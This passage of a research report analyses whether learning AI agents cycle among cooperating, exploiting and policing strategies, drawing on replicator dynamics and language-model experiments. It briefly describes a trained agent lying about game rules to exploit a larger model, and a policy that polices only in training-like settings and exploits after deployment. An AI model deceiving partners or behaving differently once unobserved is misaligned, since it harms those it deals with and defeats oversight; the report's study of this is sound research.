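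Updating the reference is less reliable when losses exceed wins. For example, with w = 1, l = 2, a Kullback–Leibler penalty and enough time for the policy to settle before each update, references that start near the center approach equal probabilities only if τ is between about 0.17 and 2.3. With a weaker penalty, the policy never settles between updates. With a stronger penalty, each update moves the reference so little that successive references follow the replicator equation's outward spiral.

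Later work removes other limitations. *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (2025) changes the payoffs in a zero-sum game asymmetrically, which stabilizes learning without moving the equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) gives bounds for the final policy under ordinary gradient training, even when the noise in the feedback does not fade. Its results require that, for any two possible pairs of player policies, the difference in their gradients pulls the two pairs together. Rock-paper-scissors without regularization does not meet this condition even when wins equal losses, because its gradients only push policies around the center.

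Some language-model training resembles the games in these proofs. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* describes preference games in which two policies compete to write the response that a judge prefers, so raising one policy's win rate lowers the other's. A penalty discourages both policies from moving away from a reference model, and the game has a single equilibrium, in which the two policies are identical.

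Policing games are not zero-sum, so damping has to exceed a threshold that depends on the payoffs. The threshold may be low. In the policing game with the milder penalty for exploiters, a regularization strength of about 0.026, with a uniform reference, would be enough to stop two separate learners from drifting apart. This calculation covers only policies that start near the mixture, and no theorem cited here guarantees that policies starting elsewhere would reach it.

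### Opponent pools

In ordinary self-play, an agent learns only to beat its latest opponent and may forget how to beat earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fictitious self-play, which instead trains each new policy against an even mixture of all earlier ones. The idea also works without changing a network's parameters. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), a language model condenses an opponent's past strategies into one written policy, which is the opponent in the next round.

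But remembering old opponents does not always end a cycle. When a loss in rock-paper-scissors subtracts more than a win adds, fictitious play approaches a loop of fixed size. Fixed opponents may not help either. Suppose an agent plays 75% of its games against current copies of itself and 25% against a fixed pool with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players. Every strategy earns the same against the pool, so the cycle continues at three quarters of its former speed, and each takeover still lasts longer than the one before.

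An uneven pool of opponents can end the cycle in policing alone rather than in a mixture. In the illustrative policing game, enforcers earn more than cooperators whenever exploiters make up over 20% of the opponents. If a developer reserved a quarter of the games for fixed exploiters, cooperators could never displace enforcers, and the learning agent would keep policing.

This works only if the exploiters keep their share of the games, which can shrink as the pool grows. Ananda Kumar added a copy of the learning agent to the pool every 10,000 games and never removed opponents. Fixed opponents played all the games at first, but by the last tenth of training they played about 30% in runs that began with 26 of them and about 3% in runs that began with one. In runs that reserved at least 40% of games for fixed opponents, they still played almost 60%. Agents trained under that rule did best against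 four kinds of outside opponent, including two language models, but finished near the bottom against the other trained agents. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the share directly, drawing opponents from 20 fixed policies 25% of the time and from the agent's own past versions otherwise.

A pool can damp the cycle if the developer chooses opponents according to how well they do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II program, used this method. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaStar's main agent trained against a league of current and past agents, meeting each opponent in proportion to that opponent's win rate against it. Three other agents searched for weaknesses, one in the main agent and two in the league as a whole. They were sometimes reset to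 an early version trained on human games, which kept reintroducing human strategies to the league, much as mutation would.

In rock-paper-scissors, AlphaStar's selection rule counteracts the cycle. When the agent leans towards rock, it meets more paper players, so rock becomes less rewarding before the agent's own copies have switched to paper. Suppose w = 1 and l = 2, the pool contains equal numbers of each strategy, and the win rates are up to date. Linearizing around the center shows that equal probabilities become stable if fewer than 75% of games are against the agent's current copies.

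*FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, uses a gentler rule that weights each past version by the square root of its win rate. It plays 80% of its games against the current policy, which is above the corresponding limit of 60%. This is not a problem in a zero-sum game, because any amount of this selection damps the cycle there. Ananda Kumar's rule favors opponents that the agent beats about half the time, and it has almost no damping effect near the center, where every match is nearly even.

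These calculations assume that the strategies are evenly represented in the pool. A pool of snapshots from a policy that is already cycling will contain mostly whichever strategy has been dominant longest. Out-of-date win rates would also delay the correction, perhaps until the agent had switched to another strategy.

AlphaStar still had weaknesses after league training. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt the league, the agents that searched for weaknesses became worse at finding them as training went on. Huang's team also points to published games in which strong human players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies.

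Evidence from other games is mixed on whether training against past versions helps. *SkyNet* (2026), which trains agents for a card game, draws 30% of opponents from past versions and credits this with preventing oscillation. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), also about a card game, agents trained against their current policy beat agents trained against past versions by one to six percentage points in every comparison. The paper attributes this to the latter agents spending part of their training on mistakes they had already learned to punish. Training against past versions is more useful when old strategies can become effective again, as they do in a policing cycle.

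Developers now use pools with language models too. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacking model alongside a varied group of defenders and reported stable training. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), language models write programs that fight one another in a simulated computer. Each new program faces a growing list of earlier ones, which favors programs that can handle many kinds of opponent. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) compared four ways of choosing opponents for models that compete on mathematics problems. All four scored higher (0.861 to 0.878) than training a single model alone (0.857). Scores can improve while strategies cycle, however, and none of these results shows that a mixture of strategies has settled.

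### Do cycles shrink as agents improve?

Even without deliberate damping, cycles might fade as agents become more skilled. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes that the strategies in games people enjoy are arranged like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles. Beginners and players who try to lose have few such cycles, mediocre players have many, and the best players have few. The middle can be extremely wide. The paper proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, though most of them would be too weak for serious play.

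To test the idea, Czarnecki and colleagues collected strategies for nine games, about 1,000 per game in most cases. They grouped strategies that players would need to mix at a similar level of skill, and the groups were largest at middling levels, as predicted. The researchers then simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while nearly all populations above a critical size reached the best strategies. In the disc game, where agents can circle endlessly without making progress, no population was large enough to avoid cycling.

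The sample of strategies may have favored this result, because most came from search algorithms that looked different distances ahead and so varied in skill by design. Trained agents of similar strength can still form cycles. Among Ananda Kumar's top 20 agents, 15% of trios beat one another in a circle, compared with the 25% expected if every match-up were a coin toss. Some of these cycles could be due to chance, because many match-ups were close and each pair played only 500 games.

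There is less reason to expect a spinning top in policing. The hypothesis concerns symmetric zero-sum games, and Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people keep playing such games partly because practice makes them better at winning. Cooperators don't lose to exploiters through lack of skill, and they displace enforcers by avoiding the work of monitoring. Skilled enforcers might monitor more efficiently, but in the illustrative game cooperators can still displace them if monitoring lowers the enforcers' payoff at all. Exploiters could also get better at avoiding detection, which would make monitoring harder again.

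## The case that trained policies are not the strategies of the model

Predictions of cycling, takeover or a stable mixture all assume that trained agents are cooperators, exploiters and enforcers in the model's sense, which they may not be. The replicator equation assumes that every agent belongs to a fixed type, that each type's share of the population can be counted, that agents copy types faithfully, and that payoffs in the game determine which types spread. If training breaks these assumptions, the equation could be mathematically sound but fail to describe trained agents.

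How well they hold depends on how the agents change.

| | Selection among separately trained agents | Several agents learning by gradient | One network in self-play | Language-model agents that copy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed types | Yes, if the developer copies winners unchanged | No, each update alters every agent | Only if training just reweights existing behaviors | The network is fixed, but its behavior varies with the prompt |
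| Countable shares | Yes | One set of probabilities per agent | Yes, if the policy ignores who its partner is | Yes for instructions, not for behavior |
| Faithful copying | Yes, until the copies train further | Nothing is copied | Nothing is copied | Exact for the text, not for the behavior |
| Payoff decides what spreads | If the developer ranks agents by it | If the reward equals it | If the reward equals it and the two players' updates don't cancel | If agents imitate those who earn more |

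The model fits selection best, apart from the effects of chance in a small population, and fits gradient training less well. Several learning rules become the replicator equation when each training step is small, but *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the classical equation leaves out exploration, neural networks and bootstrapping (training a network's predictions on its own later predictions).

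### One policy can hold all three strategies

A policy chooses actions based on what it observes, which may include who its partner is. A single network could therefore use all three strategies, exploiting cooperators, policing exploiters and cooperating with enforcers. An exploitation rate of 30% might then mean only that 30% of its partners were cooperators. With three responses to each of three kinds of partner, there are 27 possible policies, and only three treat every partner alike.

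In the illustrative policing game, the best of the 27 policies earns 3 from cooperators, 1 from exploiters and 2 from enforcers, and it can invade any mix of the three. For example, when the population is 60% cooperators, 20% exploiters and 20% enforcers, each of those strategies earns 1.4, while this conditional policy earns 2.4.

The cycle then ends, but the final population depends on how two conditional agents treat each other. The original payoff matrix doesn't specify this because it covers only the other three strategies. If each conditional agent mistakes the other for a cooperator and exploits it, both earn 0. Enforcers can then spread among conditional agents, who cooperate with them, and the population settles at 75% enforcers and 25% conditional agents. If conditional agents instead recognize one another and cooperate, they earn 2 each and take over completely.

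This example favors the conditional agents because it assumes they can identify every partner immediately and without losing any payoff. Agents that had to work out a partner's strategy during a match would make mistakes, and an exploiter they mistook for an enforcer would earn 3 from them. Still, the cycle in the three-strategy model depends partly on agents being unable to tell partners apart, which is a strange assumption to make about a capable AI system.

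Agents that recognize partners may also be able to choose them. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) notes that partner selection changes the mix of opponents a learner faces, whereas the replicator equation assumes random matching. In the 60/20/20 population, an exploiter that avoided enforcers and met everyone else at random would earn 2.25 instead of 1.4.

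### When training changes only the proportions

A single network can nevertheless behave much like a population of strategies. Barzdukas and colleagues built such a network by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, on 1,500 transcripts of multiple-choice science questions. Each question was labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions under the two labels were identical.

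Half the transcripts came from a character called Alice, who answered correctly under label A and refused to answer under label B. The other half came from Bob, who did the reverse. Every response began with the character's name, so the researchers could see which policy the model was using. After fine-tuning, the model used each policy about half the time.

Reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers, then raised the probability of Alice to 1 in five repetitions. Average accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, and accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model could still answer the questions under label B, since they were the same questions. Accuracy fell because training had selected Alice, who refuses under that label. Training on label B produced the same pattern with the labels reversed.

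Accuracy under label A should have roughly doubled, because Alice's probability did. The researchers attribute the shortfall to measuring accuracy on only the model's most probable output, which exaggerates small imbalances between the two policies. When they sampled outputs at random instead in preliminary tests, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

The same thing happened with twenty policies, each of which answered under three of six labels. Training on labels A, D and F raised the probability of the one policy that answered under all three to 1, and accuracy under the other three labels fell to zero. In another version, the labels were years and each policy refused questions from after its cutoff. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 moved the model from one cutoff to the next, but its accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero.

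This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change the shares of fixed strategies inside one network, as the replicator model requires, but weaker evidence that it usually does. The researchers created the strategies themselves, with artificial labels and mostly with named characters, and they found it hard to relax these simplifications all at once. In one variant, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. After training that favored the Chinese-reasoning policy, the model always used Chinese under the trained label but occasionally reverted to English under the other label. The proportions of the two policies therefore depended on the prompt, which a single set of shares can't represent.

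The experiment also had no opponents. Each policy's reward was fixed, so the policy with the highest reward won. The results therefore give no evidence about whether strategies inside a network would cycle when their rewards depend on one another.

For policing, the collapse under the untrained label may matter more than the reweighting. A policy that penalizes exploiters in situations resembling its training but exploits others everywhere else would count as an enforcer in any payoff matrix measured on the training game. Selection could spread it as an enforcer, and it would then exploit others after deployment.

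### What a gradient step changes

A gradient step rarely adjusts one behavior alone, because different behaviors share parameters. Barzdukas and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of tasks changed its behavior well beyond those tasks.

Training a policy to penalize exploiters can also make it penalize cooperators more often. In a toy policy, the log-odds of penalizing a partner are a + b, where a is the same for every partner and b is separate for each kind of partner. Training against exploiters raises a and the exploiters' b equally, because a small increase in either has the same effect on the log-odds. If the log-odds of penalizing exploiters rise by 6, a rises by 3, which also raises the log-odds of penalizing cooperators by 3. A policy that penalized cooperators 1% of the time would then penalize them 17% of the time, although no reward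 favored this. Matches against cooperators could undo the change, but only if penalizing them lowered the agent's reward.

An agent that penalizes cooperators and exploiters alike appears nowhere in the three-strategy matrix, and the replicator equation cannot introduce new strategies.

Evolutionary theory has ways to handle new strategies. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) starts from each agent's learning rule and derives an equation very similar to the replicator equation, but for a continuous range of policies instead of a short list. It also suggests that realistic models may need random variation whose size depends on reward. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) lets the payoffs change as stronger agents replace weaker ones. For one class of zero-sum games, it proves that the replicator equation still repeatedly returns the population close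 to its starting point, so changing payoffs do not necessarily stop the cycling. But policing games aren't zero-sum, and no comparable proof covers them.

Many algorithms also train repeatedly on stored records of past matches. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that those matches came from a combination of policies that no longer exists. In a policing cycle, an agent could keep learning to catch exploiters long after most of them had gone, whereas the replicator equation depends only on the current population.

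### Rewards that differ from the payoff

Developers often train an agent on something other than its own payoff in the game, such as a team's total score or a grader's opinion. This can change which game the agents are playing. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma where each player's reward becomes the sum of both players' payoffs, which makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium.

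Doing the same to the illustrative policing game gives these rewards.

| | against cooperator | against exploiter | against enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's reward | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Exploiter's reward | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Enforcer's reward | 3.5 | −1 | 3 |

Cooperation earns the most against every kind of partner, so cooperators displace exploiters and enforcers whatever the starting mix, and there is no cycle.

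Rare enforcers spread among exploiters because each catch earns them 1. A grader biased against confrontation could prevent this by subtracting more than 1 from an agent's reward for each penalty the agent imposed.

Some additions to the reward are harmless, such as a bonus that depends only on what the partner does, since it raises a whole column of the matrix equally. Garrido-Merchán describes a similar result for games with many steps. A developer can assign a value to each situation and reward agents for moving to more valuable ones, with later values discounted at the same rate as later rewards. This doesn't change the equilibria, although it may change which one training reaches. To find out whether the cycle analysis applies, a developer should therefore fill in the matrix with the training reward, including any bonuses, rather than the payoffs in the game's rules.

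### When one output plays both sides

In self-play, the choice of algorithm can remove the payoff from training altogether. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for group relative policy optimization, which compares each response's reward with the average of its group.

Suppose a language model writes several outputs for a zero-sum game, and the algorithm scores each output twice, once as each player. An output that earns r as the first player earns −r as the second. If both scores go into the same group, the group's average is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the output an advantage of r/σ in one role and −r/σ in the other.

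Each advantage multiplies the same gradient, which would make this output more likely. The total is (r/σ − r/σ) times that gradient, which is zero. This happens for every output in every batch, so more data does not help. If the algorithm also penalizes distance from a reference policy, only that penalty moves the policy. A developer could easily mistake a policy that had learned nothing for one that had reached equilibrium.

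The theorem does not cover self-play between separate copies of a policy, or designs that normalize the two roles' scores in separate groups. Separate groups would not help if both contained the same outputs, though, because the two advantages would still be equal and opposite. The cancellation disappears when two separately sampled outputs play each other, so a win makes the winner's output more likely and the loser's less likely. Nie and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model propose strategies for both players and rewarding it for how close the pair came to equilibrium.

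If a developer treats the whole record of a match between two copies as one output and scores it once for each player, the two scores would not cancel exactly in policing games, because these games aren't zero-sum. If the players earn u and v, and the group's payoffs have mean m and standard deviation σ, the advantages add up to (u + v − 2m)/σ. The algorithm then favors the matches with the highest total payoff, just as if the developer had chosen to reward the team. A cycle expected from the individual payoffs would never appear.

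### Copying instructions between language models

Language-model agents can change their behavior without training. For example, an agent might copy a more successful agent's description of its strategy into its own instructions. Although it copies the text exactly, it may not behave the same way as the more successful agent.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested five commercial models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each playing against itself. One line told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. The researchers also multiplied all the payoffs, presented as penalties, by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The table gives the cooperation rate of agents told they were cooperative minus that of agents told they were selfish, in percentage points.

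| | Stakes at which no penalty exceeds 1 | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the lowest stakes, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. If Qwen agents copied the instruction to be cooperative from one another, cooperation would fall as the instruction spread. Someone who counted instructions to estimate how common each strategy was would therefore be badly wrong.

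The stakes should not have mattered at all. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number makes the replicator equation run faster or slower along the same path. In a finite population where agents imitate one another, higher stakes do have an effect, because they make small differences in success more decisive. Han and colleagues modeled such a population, in which one agent copies another with probability

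1/(1 + e^(−βλΔ)),

where Δ is the other agent's advantage at the original stakes, λ is the factor that multiplies the payoffs and β sets how strongly agents respond to success. With β = 0.1, an agent copies another that did 4 points better with probability 50.1% when λ is 0.01, 60% when it is 1, and almost 100% when it is 1,000.

The model had four strategies, including unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat. At low stakes all four coexisted, but as the stakes rose defectors took over almost completely. Defectors' share was higher at the highest stakes than at the lowest in all eighty parameter settings the researchers tried. Averaged over the five language models, by contrast, the share of agents whose play most resembled unconditional defection fell from 44% at the lowest stakes to 28% at the highest.

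The share fell from 46% to 18% for GPT and from 67% to 9% for Grok, but rose slightly for the other three models in that average. The strategy labels are rough, since most games matched no textbook strategy exactly.

More importantly, the evolutionary model describes selection among strategies, while the language models were fixed and never copied strategies. Han and colleagues therefore treat the gap as descriptive, not as evidence that selection among language-model agents would depart from the evolutionary model's predictions. However, the gap shows that an agent with fixed weights and instructions can change its strategy when the same game is rewritten in different units, so such an agent is not a fixed type.

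Familiarity with a game can also matter. Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B did well on famous games but came close to equilibrium in only 34% of unnamed zero-sum games with two actions per player, and 18% of those with three. Fine-tuning on solved examples raised the three-action figure to 97%. Without such training, agents might behave differently in a policing game that resembles a well-known story than in one with the same payoffs and no story.

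### Testing the model on saved checkpoints

Defenders of the model reply that a developer can save copies of the agents during training, known as checkpoints, and treat each one as a strategy instead of defining the strategies in advance. The developer then plays the checkpoints against one another and fills in the payoff matrix with the results. It doesn't matter whether a checkpoint is a pure cooperator or a complicated conditional policy, because the matrix contains only what it earns against each of the others.

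This method, empirical game-theoretic analysis, is more than twenty years old. According to the survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), early studies used it on pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) applied it to strategies that people had often played in a game about dividing 100 troops among five battlefields. An even split of 20 troops per battlefield loses to a split of 1, 32, 33, 1 and 33. That split loses to 10, 10, 35, 35 and 10, which in turn loses to the even split. Under the replicator equation, the shares of the three strategies cycle around a mixture of all three.

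Garrido-Merchán recommends checking in this way whether a training run's history forms a ladder or a cycle. His ranking method, α-rank, models a small population in which one checkpoint occasionally replaces another, and calculates the share of time each one dominates. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, each of the three checkpoints dominates a third of the time. In a ladder, where the first checkpoint beats the other two and the second beats the third, the first dominates more than 99.99% of the time.

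The analysis can stay manageable even with many checkpoints. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that in some symmetric zero-sum games, a few coordinates are enough to follow the replicator equation exactly, even if each agent has thousands of parameters. This works when the payoff matrix has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of a few basic patterns of results. Rock-paper-scissors has rank 2, so a developer with 200 checkpoints could find that two numbers per checkpoint describe nearly all of how they perform against one another.

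A payoff matrix can always describe the checkpoints it was measured from. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), agents learned to forage alone in a world where cooperation would have earned more reward. The researchers then measured a payoff matrix, which had the structure of a stag hunt, a game in which the safe choice and the cooperative choice are both equilibria. The agents had settled on the safe one. This was consistent with the matrix, but the matrix was measured after training and would have been equally consistent with the cooperative equilibrium.

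A harder test is to use the matrix to predict the next round of training. The developer measures the payoffs and current shares, forecasts the shares after some number of updates, and only then continues training. In the illustrative game, suppose 80% of agents are cooperators and 10% each are exploiters and enforcers. Ten updates of multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 should raise exploiters to about 16% and lower enforcers to about 8%. The forecast should be more accurate than a forecast of no change. It also has to use the run's update rule, since ordinary policy gradient changes the shares of rare strategies much more slowly than multiplicative weights does.

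*Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics* (2026) scores forecasts of this kind, including some for a cyclic zero-sum game, but it uses simulated populations, not trained agents. It scores one-step predictions separately from predictions of a whole trajectory. In one set of three-strategy simulations, a method that fits equations to data had an error of 0.02 for one step and 0.20 over the trajectory. A matrix might therefore pass the test for the next round but still predict poorly whether the cycle will last.

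The matrix can also show when training has produced a new strategy. An agent that only mixes known strategies earns the average of their payoffs against each opponent, weighted by how often it plays each strategy. The conditional policy described earlier is not such a mixture. It earns 3 from cooperators, which only a pure exploiter can match, but it also earns 1 from exploiters, where a pure exploiter earns 0. If the newest checkpoint's payoffs don't fit any average of the old ones, the developer needs to add a row and a column before forecasting again. If the developer has to keep adding rows and the forecasts still fail, the three-strategy cycle is the wrong model for that run.

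Language-model agents are the hardest case for this reply because anyone can create a new strategy by writing a new prompt. Garrido-Merchán lists describing the full range of such strategies as an open problem. A matrix built from fifty prompts might accurately forecast how those fifty behave but leave out another prompt that could invade them all.

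## Do trained agents beat one another in a cycle?

The arguments about whether a cycle would last, collapse or settle down matter only if the payoffs are cyclic, meaning that exploiters can invade cooperators, enforcers can invade exploiters and cooperators can invade enforcers. A few experiments with language models provide relevant payoffs, which so far do not form a policing cycle.

### Training exploiters and reciprocators

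The most useful measurements come from Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained small language models on three two-player games of ten rounds each.

One game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would not recognize it. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier tit-for-tat example, so each player gets 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect.

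In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know the values. Each player asks for some number of each item. If the requests for an item add up to more than ten, the game divides that item in proportion to the requests.

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins, and each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players send each other one message before they make their requests. The game reveals hands and requests after every round, which exposes any lie. Two players average 27.5 per round if they always ask for everything, and 50 if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more.

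Ordinary self-play training, which rewards each player for its own score, produced exploiters. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models this way, and all of them ended up near the greedy payoff in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs began well above that level and drifted down to it. In Trust-and-Split, the models learned to state their hands honestly and then ask for every coin. The same algorithm produced cooperators in Trust-and-Split when the reward was the sum of both players' scores.

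To get agents that punish, the researchers used an algorithm called Advantage Alignment. Let Aₜ be an agent's advantage in round t, meaning how much more it earned from that round onwards than in comparable games, and let Bₜ be its partner's advantage. Ordinary policy gradient makes the agent's action in round t more or less likely in proportion to Aₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …),

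where β sets the strength of the extra term and γ, slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. In Trust-and-Split β was 2 and γ was 0.96. Suppose a greedy partner has just left the agent with an advantage of −1, and earlier rounds were neutral. An action that would now give the partner an advantage of 1, at no gain or loss to the agent, gets a score of about −1.84 and becomes less likely. If the previous round had gone well for the agent instead, the same action would get +1.84. Training therefore rewards helping a partner after good rounds and hurting it after bad ones. The algorithm needs the partner's rewards during training, but the finished agent does not.

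The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this way with eight random seeds per game. Most runs produced reciprocators, which cooperate with their own copies, turn greedy after a partner is greedy, and return to cooperating when the partner does. They closely resemble enforcers, except that they also take advantage of unconditional cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 per round against cooperators, who earned 37.1.

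Two of the eight seeds turned greedy in Split No-Comm, and two did in Trust-and-Split. The paper traces this to a training fault, though it could look like exploiters taking over. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words during play stopped matching those the training code calculated, so the updates went wrong and the model's language degraded. The method may also be fragile outside the Qwen family, since all three runs on Olmo 3 7B with the same settings ended in malformed output.

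Removing one component at a time shows what the reciprocators depend on. The table gives average rewards per round, with three seeds for each reduced version.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games that share a random setup | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
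| Without the reciprocity term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Two pure exploiters | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Without the reciprocity term, the agents became greedy in every run, even though half the games were still against past versions. Enforcement therefore arose in these experiments because the developers wrote it into the update rule, not because it increased the agents' rewards.

Once a reciprocator existed, it deterred exploitation. When the researchers froze a reciprocator and trained a new agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new agent learned to cooperate in eight seeds. The same training against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, produced an exploiter after about 50 steps. The exploiter sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins.

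### What the payoffs imply

Piche and colleagues also played the three kinds of finished agent against one another in Trust-and-Split, with these mean rewards per round.

| | against cooperator | against exploiter | against reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Exploiter earns | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocator earns | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

The paper does not study selection among these agents. The following growth rates for rare newcomers are this report's calculations from the paper's mean payoffs.

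| Nearly everyone is | Newcomer | Growth rate | Sign a policing cycle needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cooperator | exploiter | +0.7 | + |
| a cooperator | reciprocator | −5.0 | − |
| an exploiter | reciprocator | −1.3 | + |
| an exploiter | cooperator | −10.0 | − |
| a reciprocator | cooperator | −4.5 | + |
| a reciprocator | exploiter | −11.6 | − |

Taken at face value, the results show no cycle. Exploiters can invade cooperators, but no strategy can invade exploiters or reciprocators, so a population of either is stable. Under the replicator equation, the starting mix of strategies determines which of the two prevails.

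In a population of exploiters and reciprocators, reciprocators spread only if they make up more than 1.3/(1.3 + 11.6), or about 10%, of the total. At 5%, reciprocators average 27.0 and exploiters 27.6. At 20%, reciprocators average 29.3 and exploiters 28.0.

A population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators, exploiters and reciprocators becomes a population of reciprocators. One that starts with 98% cooperators and 1% of each other type ends up all exploiters. Reciprocators do badly among cooperators, and by the time exploiters are common, hardly any reciprocators remain to resist them. A developer who started with a cooperative population and a few reciprocators as a safeguard could therefore lose the safeguard before needing it.

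Across the eight seeds, a reciprocator earned a mean of 26.2 against an exploiter, with a standard deviation of 1.4, while two exploiters always earned 27.5 each. The gap is smaller than the standard deviation, so a few individual reciprocators may well be able to invade exploiters. The mean is more certain, with a standard error of about 0.5, so the true mean is probably below 27.5.

It is much less certain whether cooperators among reciprocators earn less than the reciprocators do. Cooperators earned 37.1 ± 9.6 and reciprocators 41.6 ± 8.5. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5, as large as the difference. They probably aren't independent, since each seed's cooperator played the reciprocator with the same seed number, but the paper doesn't report the difference for each seed.

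A policing cycle would require both of these signs to flip. The other four are already what the cycle needs, and on average they look fairly secure.

Most of the spread among reciprocators probably comes from the two faulty seeds. If those two earned 27.5 against their own copies, the other six must have averaged 46.3, and this split alone would produce a standard deviation of 8.1 to 8.7, depending on the formula. The reported figure is 8.5. If the two seeds played exactly like the trained exploiters, leaving them out narrows the cooperators' disadvantage among reciprocators from 4.5 to 2.7, but doesn't reverse any sign or change the 10% threshold.

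The other two games have a similar structure. For Split No-Comm, the paper gives every payoff except what two cooperators earn from each other, which is 127.5 under the game's rules. For the prisoner's dilemma, the table below assumes that a reciprocator plays exact tit-for-tat, so it loses the first round to an exploiter and defects from then on.

| | Reciprocator from exploiter | Exploiter from exploiter | Exploiter from reciprocator | Reciprocator from reciprocator | Share reciprocators need |
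|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 6% |
| Split No-Comm | 82.0 | 82.5 | 86.5 | 109.8 | 2% |
| Trust-and-Split | 26.2 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 10% |

In each game, a lone reciprocator does slightly worse than the exploiters around it, because it has to be exploited before it can respond. This initial loss matters less in longer games. In a prisoner's dilemma of n rounds, tit-for-tat does better than the exploiters once its share of the population exceeds 1/(2n − 3), which is 6% for ten rounds and 0.5% for a hundred.

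The games differ in how cooperators fare among reciprocators. In Split No-Comm, cooperators earn 102.7 and reciprocators earn 109.8, so cooperators cannot invade. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn exactly as much as tit-for-tat players, so only chance changes the mix. If cooperators happened to drift above about 44% of the population, exploiters could spread again until tit-for-tat players drove the exploiters back. This is the closest these measurements come to a policing cycle, but it depends on random drift, and cooperators never have an advantage.

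### What would make these payoffs cyclic

Policing carries no payoff penalty in any of the three games, since every player sees its partner's past moves automatically, and it earns no bounty. Adding both a penalty and a bounty for policing would reverse the two signs.

Suppose a reciprocator in Trust-and-Split paid 5 per round for monitoring and received a bounty of 7.3 per round when facing an exploiter. It would earn 28.5 among exploiters, 1 more than exploiters earn from one another. Reciprocators would earn 36.6 among themselves, slightly less than the 37.1 a cooperator would earn among them. Reciprocators could then invade exploiters, cooperators could invade reciprocators, and exploiters could invade cooperators.

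But a real population would probably lose one of the strategies in the first circuit. The invasion rates would be 0.7, 1 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.35, and the rates of decline would be 10, 10 and 6.6, which multiply to 660. Each circuit would eventually take 660/0.35, or almost 1,900, times as long as the one before. Cyclic payoffs would therefore not be enough to show that the cycle persists among agents like these.

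### Other groups of agents

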